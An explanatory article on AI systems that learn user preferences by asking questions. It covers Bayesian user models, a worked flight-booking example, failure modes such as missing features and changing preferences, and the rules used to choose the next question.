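# Systems that learn what a user wants by asking: how they work and how reliable they are

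## What these systems do, and the ideas they rest on

Preference elicitation means finding out what somebody wants by asking them. Doctors do it before recommending a test, and travel agents before booking a holiday. Since the 1990s researchers have built computer systems that do it too. Such a system asks the user a question, uses the answer to revise its estimate of what the user wants, and repeats until it has enough information to recommend something or to act. The estimate and its uncertainty make up the system's user model.

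These systems ask questions because people leave so much out of a first request. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. Following the instruction exactly, the agent may well buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller never mentioned layovers, perhaps because wanting to avoid a long one seemed too obvious to mention.

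In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report. They took 203 requests that a researcher had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the last version held information missing from the first. The added information was most often a limit on time, place or population, or the right technical term; in a third of the 176 it was a preference about the answer itself. These requests show what people leave out, but not how often requests in general fall short, because the sample includes only requests that somebody felt the need to reword.

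Users don't state the missing details clearly once a conversation is under way, either. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a travel-planning test built around three behaviours of real users. They start before they have worked out their goals, reveal what they want gradually, and express it indirectly. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight may say only that their schedule is always packed.

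### The loop

A system that asks goes through five steps.

1. It holds a user model. At the start this rests on whatever its designers know about people in general.
2. It chooses a question.
3. It gets an answer from the user.
4. It revises the user model to take account of that answer.
5. It either goes back and asks something else, or stops and acts.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe nearly this cycle for medical decisions. Before each question, their program works out the best recommendation it could make with what it already knows. It then estimates how much the patient stands to lose if it stops there, and asks another question only if the expected loss is above a set threshold. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, explains that stopping early can work because a good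 decision usually doesn't require full knowledge of what the user wants. For example, a traveller's feelings about layovers are irrelevant if no flight on the route has one.

A user who gives a one-off instruction has to foresee which details will matter, which is hard to do before seeing the options. An assistant that asks questions can look at the options first. If it finds that the cheapest fare involves a night in an airport, it can ask whether the user would accept that. Answering questions takes time and patience, though, and Chajewska and colleagues doubted that many people would use a tool that needed an interview of several hours.

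The other alternative is to ask nothing and learn from behaviour. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* that large commercial recommender systems mostly work this way, estimating preferences from the data users generate by using the service. This requires no effort from the user, but the system can learn only from the evidence their behaviour happens to provide. For example, if someone has only flown at an employer's expense, even a long booking history contains almost no evidence of what they would pay to avoid a layover.

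In a related approach, learning from demonstrations, a person performs a task and the system infers what they were trying to achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists four difficulties with this approach: several different goals generally fit the same demonstrations, somebody has to be able to do the task well, the system struggles to outdo its teacher, and people often don't behave the way they would like a machine to behave on their behalf. Asking avoids much of this, because a person can judge between two results without being able to produce either, and because the system can ask about exactly what it is unsure of. But it still depends on the answers reflecting what the person wants.

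### The basic terms

The user model's uncertainty is usually about a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person wants more. For flights, the rule might lower the number as the fare rises and lower it further for each hour of waiting. This is a compact way to write down how a person trades one thing against another, and it lets a program rank flights the person has never seen. Nobody supposes that travellers have such a formula in their heads. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, researchers call the same thing a reward function.

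The system considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability. The probabilities before an answer are called the prior, and those after it are called the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question. Vendrov and colleagues take the first prior from past interactions with other users, and Chajewska and colleagues take it from a medical database of other patients' preferences. Both systems start by treating a new person as a typical member of some group, and how well that works depends on the group.

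The system also needs a response model to get from prior to posterior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. A response model is an assumption about how likely a person with given wants is to give each possible answer. If a traveller picks the faster, more expensive flight, that is evidence that they hate waiting only to the extent that people who hate waiting pick such flights more often than people who don't. The simplest response model assumes that people always choose the option they like better, while others allow for mistakes.

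That leaves the word "wants", which covers at least three different things.

- A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose. A traveller tells the assistant that layovers don't bother them.
- A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices imply. The same traveller keeps paying extra for direct flights.
- An informed preference is what the person would want after getting the relevant facts and thinking them over. The traveller might happily take the layover on learning that the direct flight is usually late, or refuse it on learning that it involves changing airports at midnight.

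Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws similar distinctions among the things an AI system might aim to satisfy and argues that the differences are significant. Gabriel's "ideal preferences" roughly correspond to informed ones.

### Why "what the user really wants" has no single test

Suppose an assistant concludes that a traveller would pay $30 to avoid an hour of layover. How would anyone check?

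If one asks the traveller directly, the answer depends on how one asks. According to Chajewska and colleagues, it is well documented that different elicitation techniques produce very different results for the same person. They add that a significant share of people give inconsistent answers even after training in how to respond.

A system could track what the traveller buys. Purchases have the advantage of costing money, but they can be mistakes, made in a hurry or on bad information. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what a person has come to expect). Gabriel makes the more basic point that no amount of data about what people do settles what an AI system ought to do for them, since the people could be wrong.

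An informed preference avoids those objections by definition, but it can't be observed. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how much thinking is enough, and reasonable people could disagree.

A preference may also not exist until somebody asks about it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, which asked about ten features such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, or say they were unsure and request examples or a technical explanation. All of them requested help on at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Saracay and colleagues interpret this as people constructing preferences during the conversation. The sample is small, and the results would be the same if the help had only reminded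 people of tastes they already had. Under either interpretation, a system that had only asked "which neckline?" would have got an "I don't know" or a guess.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the view that people construct their preferences. If they build them out of their values, norms and reasons, then a preference is evidence of those things, and a system shouldn't treat it as the final target. Even a perfectly measured preference might not be the right thing to satisfy.

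In practice, researchers choose a measure of success. Ellis and Huang score an AI agent by how many of a person's later choices it predicts. Others use a simulated user, a program that answers in place of a person. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated traveller a fixed reward function and counts how often the assistant recommends the flight that the function ranks highest. This test has a right answer because the experimenters set the reward function. With a real traveller, there is no such answer to check against, only different measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

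### A short history

The oldest part of these systems is a type of question called the standard gamble, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory in the 1940s. An interviewer offers a person a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best possible outcome and the worst, then varies the odds until the person has no preference between the two. If that happens at a 70% chance of the best outcome, the certain outcome gets a utility of 0.7, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices systematically, built on this method. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* became a standard reference for choosing among options with many attributes. Around the same time, market researchers took up conjoint analysis. They showed people products described by lists of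 features, asked which they preferred, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each feature carried.

The standard gamble takes a long time because every outcome needs its own series of questions. In 2000, Chajewska, Koller and Parr treated the utility function as an unknown with a probability distribution and asked only the questions most likely to improve the decision, rather than trying to measure the whole function. They tested this method on prenatal diagnosis, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and women differ greatly in how they weigh that against the risk of an undetected condition. The decision model had 108 possible outcomes. Using preference data from 51 pregnant women and the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, though the worst case took 16. The program simulated answers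 from the women's stored utilities, so no patient took the shortened interview and the results don't reflect mistakes in answering.

Boutilier (2002) relaxed that last assumption by allowing for wrong answers. He also assigned a penalty to each question and had the system plan several questions ahead. Planning ahead matters because sometimes no single answer could change the decision, but two together could. A program that looks only one question ahead would then ask nothing.

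Roboticists came to the same ideas from a different problem. They found it hard to write reward functions by hand, and people were poor demonstrators, partly because a robot arm with many joints is difficult to steer. In 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons instead, by showing a person two behaviours and asking which is better. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published a method by which the robot chooses which pair to show. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis from Sadigh's group, explains that one comparison carries far less information than a full demonstration, so a robot that picks its pairs poorly will use up a lot of human time.

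Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train deep reinforcement learning systems. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often cite this paper as the seminal reference for reinforcement learning from human feedback, although it used the older term "preference-based". The method later became a standard part of training chatbots. The purpose also changed somewhat, because developers usually pool many people's judgements into a single reward function, whereas a doctor or a travel assistant wants to know what one particular person prefers.

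In 2023 researchers began using language models to ask the questions. A language model can ask about anything and make some sense of a free-form reply, so these systems no longer needed a fixed menu of gambles and comparisons. At first they also dropped the explicit probabilities. Qiu and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested on flight recommendations hardly improved after the first round of feedback, and that training them to imitate a program that calculates the probabilities helped a good deal. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to copy such a program's questions as well as its beliefs, which in a sense brings back the methods used in 2000.

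### A traveller and three numbers

Flight booking has long been a popular test case. Greg Linden, Steve Hanks and Neal Lesh described an automated travel assistant in 1997, and *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) turned the problem into a game in which the assistant either guesses the user's preferred flight or asks for another description. In Qiu and colleagues' version, flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and there are 624 possible kinds of traveller, all equally likely at the start.

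A much smaller version is enough to show how the parts fit together. An assistant is booking a flight for a traveller, and the available itineraries differ only in fare and in hours of layover. The assistant lacks one fact, which is how much the traveller would pay to avoid an hour of layover. Call this amount *v*. The utility of an itinerary, in dollars, is then

utility = −(fare) − *v* × (hours of layover)

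and the assistant should book whichever itinerary comes out highest, i.e. least negative. It considers three possibilities: *v* is $10, $30 or $90. The $10 traveller will sit in an airport all afternoon to save some money. The $90 traveller will pay a lot to get home. The assistant has no reason to favour any of the three, so its prior gives each a probability of 1/3.

Real travellers don't fall into three types, and a person may mind the sixth hour of waiting more than the first, or mind waiting more at night. But the assistant's choice is realistic enough. It can book now based on that prior, or it can first show the traveller two itineraries and ask which one they would take.

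## How an answer changes the estimate

The assistant shows the traveller two flights. Flight A costs $60 more than flight B but has three hours less waiting. The traveller picks A.

The three hours are worth 3*v* dollars, so if travellers never made mistakes, picking A would mean that *v* is more than $20, and the assistant could rule out the $10 hypothesis. But people misread screens and choose in a hurry, so someone who hardly minds waiting will sometimes pick A. How far the answer should move the estimate depends on how often that happens.

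### Bayes' rule with three hypotheses

The usual response model is the logistic choice model, in which people pick the better option more often the larger its advantage. Researchers also call it the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options, and they call people who follow it Boltzmann-rational. For the two flights it is

P(A | *v*) = exp(β × U(A)) / [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

P(A | *v*) is the probability that a traveller who values an hour at *v* dollars picks A. U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the two flights to that traveller, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the traveller picks the better flight: at β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the mistakes disappear. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × U(A)) gives a handier form:

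P(A | *v*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(A) − U(B)]))

So only the difference between the utilities matters. This example assumes β = 1/30 per dollar, which gives a traveller a 73% chance of picking a flight that is $30 better for them and an 88% chance of picking one that is $60 better. Vendrov and colleagues write the same model with a "temperature", which is 1/β, or $30 here.

Flight A's advantage is 3*v* − 60 dollars. For each hypothesis the assistant puts that number into the formula, and then applies Bayes' rule:

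P(*v* | A) = P(A | *v*) × P(*v*) / P(A)

P(*v*) is the prior probability of a hypothesis and P(*v* | A) is its posterior. P(A) is the overall chance of getting answer A, which is the sum of P(A | *v*) × P(*v*) over all three hypotheses. Dividing by P(A) makes the posteriors add up to 1.

| Value of an hour (*v*) | Prior | A's advantage | Chance of picking A | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
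| $10 | 0.33 | −$30 | 0.27 | 0.090 | 0.13 |
| $30 | 0.33 | $30 | 0.73 | 0.244 | 0.37 |
| $90 | 0.33 | $210 | 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

The answer makes $10 much less likely but doesn't rule it out. It does much less to distinguish $30 from $90, because a traveller of either type would probably have picked A.

The average of *v* rises from about $43 to about $57. That can be enough to change the booking. Suppose another itinerary costs $150 more than the cheapest one and also saves three hours. Before the answer, the assistant would value the saving at $130 and book the cheap flight. Afterwards it would value the saving at $172 and pay for the faster one. (With a utility formula like this one, the best booking depends only on the average of *v*, though the spread still matters for deciding whether to ask more.)

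Suppose the assistant then asks whether the traveller would pay $180 to save the same three hours, and they say no. The probabilities become 0.26, 0.69 and 0.05, and the average falls to about $28. Asking the two questions in the opposite order would give the same result.

That convenience depends on assuming, as Vendrov and colleagues also do, that each answer is independent of the others once the person's utility function is fixed. In practice, a person's mistakes are often related. If the traveller thinks the times on the screen include the flight itself, every answer will be wrong in the same way, and asking more questions will make the assistant's estimate more certain but no more accurate.

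### Other forms a user model can take

The flight formula is a small example of a very common design, in which the system learns one weight for each feature on a list. Such a model needs few answers, and anyone can read the weights, but it can't represent a trade-off that varies. If the sixth hour of waiting is worse than the first, or waiting is worse at night, a single weight per hour will be wrong somewhere. Designers can patch this by adding features, such as "hours beyond the fourth", but they have to think of them. Vendrov and colleagues note that fixed weights are less restrictive when the features come from a machine-learned description of the items instead of a catalogue. However, those features may not correspond to anything a person could name.

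A Gaussian process doesn't use weights. It gives every possible option an uncertain utility and assumes that similar options have similar utilities, so an answer about a four-hour layover also shifts the estimates for three and five hours but barely changes the estimate for twelve. The model can fit almost any smooth curve, but it needs more answers, and its estimates stay uncertain for options unlike those it has asked about. Someone also has to define "similar". Two four-hour layovers, one ending at 11 p.m. and the other at 1 a.m., are the same length, but a user may value them very differently if the last train home leaves at midnight.

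Neural reward models learn their own features. A network takes in a description of an option, or a recording of a robot's movements, and outputs a number. It can represent very complicated preferences, but it has thousands of adjustable weights or far more, and a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. Training a separate network for each user is therefore usually impractical. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that people's preferences vary along only a few dimensions, so a few numbers can describe a new user. If someone's preferences fall outside those dimensions, the model can only approximate them.

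Some systems use no probabilities. They keep every utility function consistent with the user's answers so far and discard the rest. They often decide by minimax regret, choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Before the traveller has answered anything, booking A risks losing $30 (if *v* is $10) and booking B risks losing $210 (if *v* is $90), so the system picks A. This method needs no prior, which helps when there is no good data on other users. But it doesn't distinguish likely utility functions from far-fetched ones, and in its simple form a single mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the user's true utility function.

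Finally, the user model can be a written profile in a language model's context, the text the model reads before replying. "Hates long layovers with the children, doesn't mind them alone" fits on one line but would be awkward to write as weights. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues compared text about a user with records of ratings and purchases. Using six datasets from Amazon and Goodreads, they gave GPT-5, with no further training, a user's past reviews and descriptions of the items, and had it rank the items by how likely the user was to choose them. A standard recommender, which learns from the ratings and purchases of many users, needed about a million of these records to match it. Their explanation is that a purchase records one choice, whereas a review mentions characteristics that many products share. Combining the two kinds of data worked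 better than using either alone.

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trains one model to write a summary of each user and another to predict the user's choices from it. The predictions were 11–77% more accurate than those of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. Part of that gain presumably comes from personalizing at all, since the standard model makes the same predictions for everybody. The improvement over the best existing personalized method was 25%.

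Written profiles don't suit everyone, though. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Agah, 2026) compared them with numerical summaries of viewing history on a working streaming service. The numerical summaries did better for the roughly four-fifths of viewers who keep watching the same sort of thing, while the written profiles did better for people whose next choices departed from their history. The written profiles also shifted recommendations towards popular titles, so the service showed much less of its catalogue.

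The larger problem with a written profile is that it has no rule for revising it. A profile might read "probably dislikes layovers", but it doesn't give a probability or specify how that probability should change after the traveller accepts a layover. The revision depends on how well the language model handles new evidence, and most of the models in Qiu and colleagues' flight test made little use of it after the first round.

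### When the exact calculation is too large

Updating three hypotheses takes three multiplications. With ten features and ten possible values for each weight, there are ten billion combinations, and the weights of a neural network have far more. Systems of that size have to approximate the posterior.

One approach, the particle filter, draws a sample of, say, a thousand utility functions, called particles, from the prior. After each answer it gives more weight to the particles that made the answer likely, and from time to time it drops the lightest and copies the heaviest. The sample can represent any shape of belief, including a split one, such as the belief that a traveller is either very patient or very impatient. After many answers, however, nearly all the weight may rest on a few particles, none of them especially close to the truth. Practical versions add small random changes to the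 copies to keep some variety.

Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions, usually bell curves, and find the one that best fits the posterior. This is fast, but a single bell curve can't represent a belief split between two distant values. If the evidence indicates that *v* is either $10 or $90, the fitted curve may centre on $50, which is wrong in either case.

For neural networks, the popular shortcut is to train several networks separately on the same answers, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Another is dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the output varies. Ensembles take a lot of computation, and researchers dispute how well dropout measures uncertainty.

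*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes PreferenceEKF, a method that needs less computation. It adapts the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate of each quantity, along with a table of how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are correlated. When a measurement arrives, the filter updates both the estimates and the table with a formula that treats any curved relationship as a straight line near the current estimate. PreferenceEKF tracks the network's weights, and each measurement is a person's choice between two options.

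The table is the obstacle because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Even the small network in Zhou and Biyik's main experiments has more than 4,000 weights, so the table would need over 16 million entries. Earlier work found that training mostly moves a network's weights along relatively few directions. Zhou and Biyik therefore train the network briefly on a small batch of answered comparisons, find the 200 main directions in which the weights moved, and from then on adjust the network only along those. This shrinks the table to 40,000 entries. Each update uses only the newest answer, whereas the competing methods retrain on all the answers so far. To choose the next question, the system draws 100 complete networks from the current belief and looks for a comparison on which their predictions differ informatively.

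Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and mazes, with 60 questions per task. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out choices at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times faster than the slowest method. On the one task where they checked its stated probabilities in detail, it had the lowest calibration error (the gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right) and came second on another common measure.

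The better estimates didn't lead to noticeably better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned reward functions, all the methods performed about as well as each other, and either matched or fell slightly below training on the true reward. The test also favoured the system, because a program generated the answers using the same logistic choice model that the system assumes. With answers from crowd-sourced human annotators, none of the methods predicted well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to pooling people with different preferences, which one bell curve can't represent. That is plausible, but people also make mistakes that don't follow the logistic model, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. For an assistant that serves one person, the more relevant test would use many answers from that person.

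### When the real concern is missing from the model

All these methods divide probability among the hypotheses they were given. If none is right, more answers can make the estimate worse.

Suppose the traveller hardly minds waiting, so *v* is really $10, but would pay $150 to avoid a night in an airport. The assistant's model has no feature for nights. It asks ten questions, each offering a flight that costs $60 more and saves three hours, and the cheaper flight always happens to include a night in the airport. The more expensive flight is worth $30 + $150 − $60 = $120 more to the traveller, so they will nearly always pick it. If they pick it all ten times, the probabilities for $10, $30 and $90 become roughly 0.000002, 0.04 and 0.96.

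The assistant now assigns a probability close to 1 to a wrong estimate of what the traveller wants. Given two daytime itineraries, it will choose one that costs $200 more to save three hours, because it estimates that those hours are worth about $262 to the traveller, when they are actually worth $30.

The mistake can't be detected from the answers, either. Under the $90 hypothesis, this exact run of answers had a 99% chance, so the model looks excellent. It will continue to until the assistant books a flight with a wait that is long but not overnight, or overnight but not long.

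Varying the questions helps only partly. Suppose the cheaper itinerary includes a night in the airport in five of the questions, and the traveller pays to avoid it. In the other five it doesn't, and the traveller takes the cheaper flight. The assistant now rules out $90 and splits its belief evenly between $10 and $30. It would therefore accept a night in the airport to save $100, although this traveller would pay $180 to avoid it (three hours of waiting plus the night).

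This time there is a warning sign. Those ten answers had a probability of about 0.0003 under either surviving hypothesis, compared with about 0.001 if they had been chosen by coin toss. The posterior doesn't show this because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. Dividing by P(A) makes the posteriors add up to 1 however badly all the hypotheses predicted the answers. A system can catch the problem by checking its predictions against held-out choices or against simple guessing. These checks can reveal that something is missing, but to find out what, the system would need a way for the user to tell it, such as a question that accepts an answer in the user's own words.

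### When the user's wants change

The calculations so far also assume that *v* stays the same. Suppose that over several trips the traveller has refused five times to pay $60 to save three hours, and the assistant now gives *v* = $10 a probability of 99.3%. Then the traveller has a baby, and saving an hour in an airport becomes worth $90 to them, so they accept every such offer from then on. How many acceptances does it take before the assistant considers $90 the most likely value?

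The assistant would need 92 acceptances to outweigh the five refusals. A traveller who values an hour at $90 would refuse that offer less than once in a thousand times, so five refusals count as overwhelming evidence against $90, and the assistant cannot treat old refusals as out of date. Even if it switched to a more informative question, $180 for the same three hours, it would need ten acceptances.

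The standard remedy is to use a model in which *v* can change. Before each new answer, the assistant can assume a small chance, say 5%, that the traveller's *v* has been redrawn at random from the three values. This keeps a little probability on every hypothesis. After the same five refusals, three acceptances are then enough to make $90 the most probable value. The Kalman filter in PreferenceEKF includes a similar step before each update, which can let the weights drift slightly.

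But a system that detects change quickly is also more likely to infer a change that hasn't happened. If the traveller's wants haven't changed and they accept one offer by mistake, the version that allows for change lowers its belief in $10 from 98% to 86%, while the version that doesn't lowers it from 99% to 98%. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a test of conversational assistants, describes how an assistant can act on an old preference as though it were current, treat the user as having changed position when they haven't, or ignore a hint of change that it should have asked about.

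People often only hint at what they want. The traveller may mention the baby but not layovers. A program that learns only from choices between flights can't use that hint, but a language model can, because it can read the whole conversation and presumably has some information about what travelling with a baby is like.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this kind of inference. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, and the users mentioned the events without restating what they wanted. The models read a user's full history and chose which of five replies suited that user now. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the user's old preference. In one case, a restaurant owner going through a breakup asked for stories and imagery.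 Later the restaurant burned down, the owner won a heritage award and ran for city council, and their recorded preference changed to step-by-step plans.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Most scored no better than the 20% expected from guessing. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated reply more than a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected if they chose at random among the four wrong replies. Li and colleagues conclude that the models often find the old preference in the history but fail to revise it. The pattern held for shorter and longer histories, and whether users had first stated their preferences openly or only implied them.

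The low scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues picked the questions. They kept only those that five language models all got wrong without seeing the history, about 9% of the candidates. A model that ignores the history and picks the reply that sounds best will tend to make the same mistakes, so it can easily score below 20%. The right answers are also debatable, since they are whatever the generating program recorded. For example, someone could run for city council and still like stories. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. These factors are less likely to explain the preference for outdated replies, because it appeared in all 25 models.

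How an assistant stores its notes may be part of the problem. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that if an assistant overwrites old notes, it can no longer distinguish a preference that has changed from one the user has withdrawn. If it keeps everything, contradictory notes accumulate and nothing shows which is current. *HabitusMem* instead stores each belief about the user with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and its current status. For the traveller, the assistant might store the belief that they refuse to pay for shorter layovers, based on five bookings, all made when travelling alone before the baby arrived. It would then have good reason to ask again before booking a flight for three.

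## How the next question is chosen

Once an assistant has a reason to ask, it has to choose one question from many. Even in the flight example, with a single unknown and two flights per question, it could ask whether the traveller would pay $60, $150 or any other price to save three hours. Most systems score the candidate questions with a formula and ask the one that scores highest. Researchers commonly use four such formulas, which can give different questions the highest score.

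### Expected information gain

The most widely applicable rule picks the question that should reduce the system's uncertainty the most. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the hypotheses, and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If one hypothesis has all the probability, the entropy is 0. The assistant's equal priors on three kinds of traveller have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

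The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

EIG = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the assistant is back at its equal priors and is considering two questions. In both, flight A saves three hours compared with flight B. A costs $60 more in the first question and $150 more in the second.

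| | A costs $60 more | A costs $150 more |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy now | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Chance that the traveller picks A | 0.666 | 0.373 |
| Entropy if they pick A | 1.420 | 0.605 |
| Entropy if they pick B | 0.850 | 1.066 |
| Average entropy after the answer | 1.230 | 0.894 |
| Expected information gain | 0.355 | 0.691 |

The $150 question gives nearly twice as much information because it separates the traveller who values an hour at $90 from the other two. That traveller picks A 98% of the time, compared with 12% for the $30 traveller and 2% for the $10 traveller. The $60 question is a close choice for both the $10 and the $30 traveller, so each picks the flight that is worse for them 27% of the time.

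The same quantity can be written the other way round, in terms of the answer:

EIG = H(answer) − average over *v* of H(answer, given *v*)

The first term is how unsure the assistant is about which flight the traveller will pick. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew *v*, because people make mistakes. The difference is 0.92 − 0.56 = 0.36 bits for the $60 question and 0.95 − 0.26 = 0.69 bits for the $150 question. The two answers are about equally hard to predict, but for the $60 question most of the uncertainty comes from possible mistakes, which reveal nothing about the traveller.

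Under the logistic choice model, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, so choosing questions by information gain favours those with high stakes. An offer to save ten hours for $600 would yield 0.92 bits, the most any question can yield by separating one of three equally likely travellers from the other two. But any information-gain score depends on the accuracy of its response model, and this one assumes that ten hours are worth exactly ten times as much as one and that people answer questions about very long layovers as reliably as the model predicts.

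### Questions that nobody can answer

Another rule, volume removal, tries to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. In Bayes' rule, the products of prior and chance add up to less than 1 until the final rescaling. Volume removal picks the question that should bring that total down the most:

expected volume removed = 1 − Σ P(answer)²

Choosing the question whose answer will eliminate the most probability would work well if people never made mistakes. Each answer would either rule out a hypothesis or leave it intact, and the best question would eliminate half the probability whichever option the person picked. The method that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published for robots in 2017 uses this rule.

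This scoring method fails when the response model allows for mistakes. If the assistant shows the traveller two identical flights, every kind of traveller picks at random, so every hypothesis loses half its weight and the total falls to 0.5. The question therefore scores 0.50, the highest possible score with two options, while the $150 question scores 0.47 and the $60 question 0.44. But the assistant learns nothing from the answer, because every hypothesis lost the same share of its weight and rescaling restores the original probabilities.

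Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that identical options always maximise the volume removal formula. They think volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tends to settle on a different one, which is often nearly as bad. Their example is a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when the user is equally likely to prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting that range in half means asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and nobody could tell those apart.

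Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the assistant's. If two flights are identical, the assistant sees either choice as equally likely, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. But every kind of traveller would also be equally likely to choose either flight, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The rule therefore favours questions that people find easy, without a separate term for easiness.

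Bıyık and colleagues tested this with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot. Each got 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, while volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't distinguish. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. The samples were small, and participants first ranked the relevant features to make their answers more consistent, so the study is a weak test of how the information-gain rule performs when answers are unstable.

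### Questions that improve the decision

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the user as equally worth removing. An assistant with a flight to book needs only enough information to book the right one. The value of information measures how much better the final choice should be because the assistant asked:

VOI = Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − (best expected utility now)

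Suppose the airline sells two flights, and the faster one saves three hours for $150 more. With equal priors, the assistant would book the cheaper flight if it asked nothing. If it asks the $150 question, the traveller has a 37% chance of picking A. The assistant would then switch to the faster flight, which would be worth $97 more to the traveller on average. If the traveller picks B, the assistant still books the cheaper flight. The question is therefore worth 0.37 × $97, or about $36.

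If the faster flight costs only $60 more, the assistant would book it with equal priors, and that would be a mistake only for the $10 traveller.

| Question | Information gain | Worth if the faster flight costs $150 more | Worth if it costs $60 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costs $60 more | 0.355 bits | $14.58 | $4.56 |
| A costs $150 more | 0.691 bits | $36.18 | $0 |

In the last column, the more informative question is worthless because the assistant books the faster flight whatever the traveller answers. If the traveller refuses to pay $150, they are probably either a $10 or a $30 traveller, with about equal probability, and the faster flight is still better by an average of 39 cents. If they agree to pay, it is better by much more.

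Calculating the value of information is slow when there are many options, because for every candidate question the system has to find the best option after every possible answer. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, propose a shortcut. Their rule shows the user the set of options whose best member has the highest expected utility:

qEUBO(*x*₁, …, *x*q) = E[max(*u*(*x*₁), …, *u*(*x*q))]

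Here *x*₁ to *x*q are the options shown, *u* is the user's unknown utility function, and E is the average over the system's current beliefs. In effect, the system draws up the best shortlist it can and asks the user to pick from it. If the airline sells only two flights, both are on the shortlist, so the assistant would ask the $60 question exactly when the faster flight costs $60 more.

Astudillo and colleagues prove that if users make no mistakes, the highest-scoring shortlist is also a question with the highest value of information. If users' mistakes follow the logistic model, the guarantee weakens by a fixed amount. With two options shown, the expected result is at most 0.28/β (about $8 in the flight example) below the best that error-free answers could achieve.

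With two options per question, the rule did best on five of six test problems, which included choosing sushi and adjusting an animation to look like fire. One of the rules it beat chooses questions by how much information they give about which option is best. Showing four options instead of two led to good choices in fewer questions, but going from four to six helped less. Programs gave all the answers, however, so the tests didn't account for any extra difficulty people might have comparing four animations instead of two.

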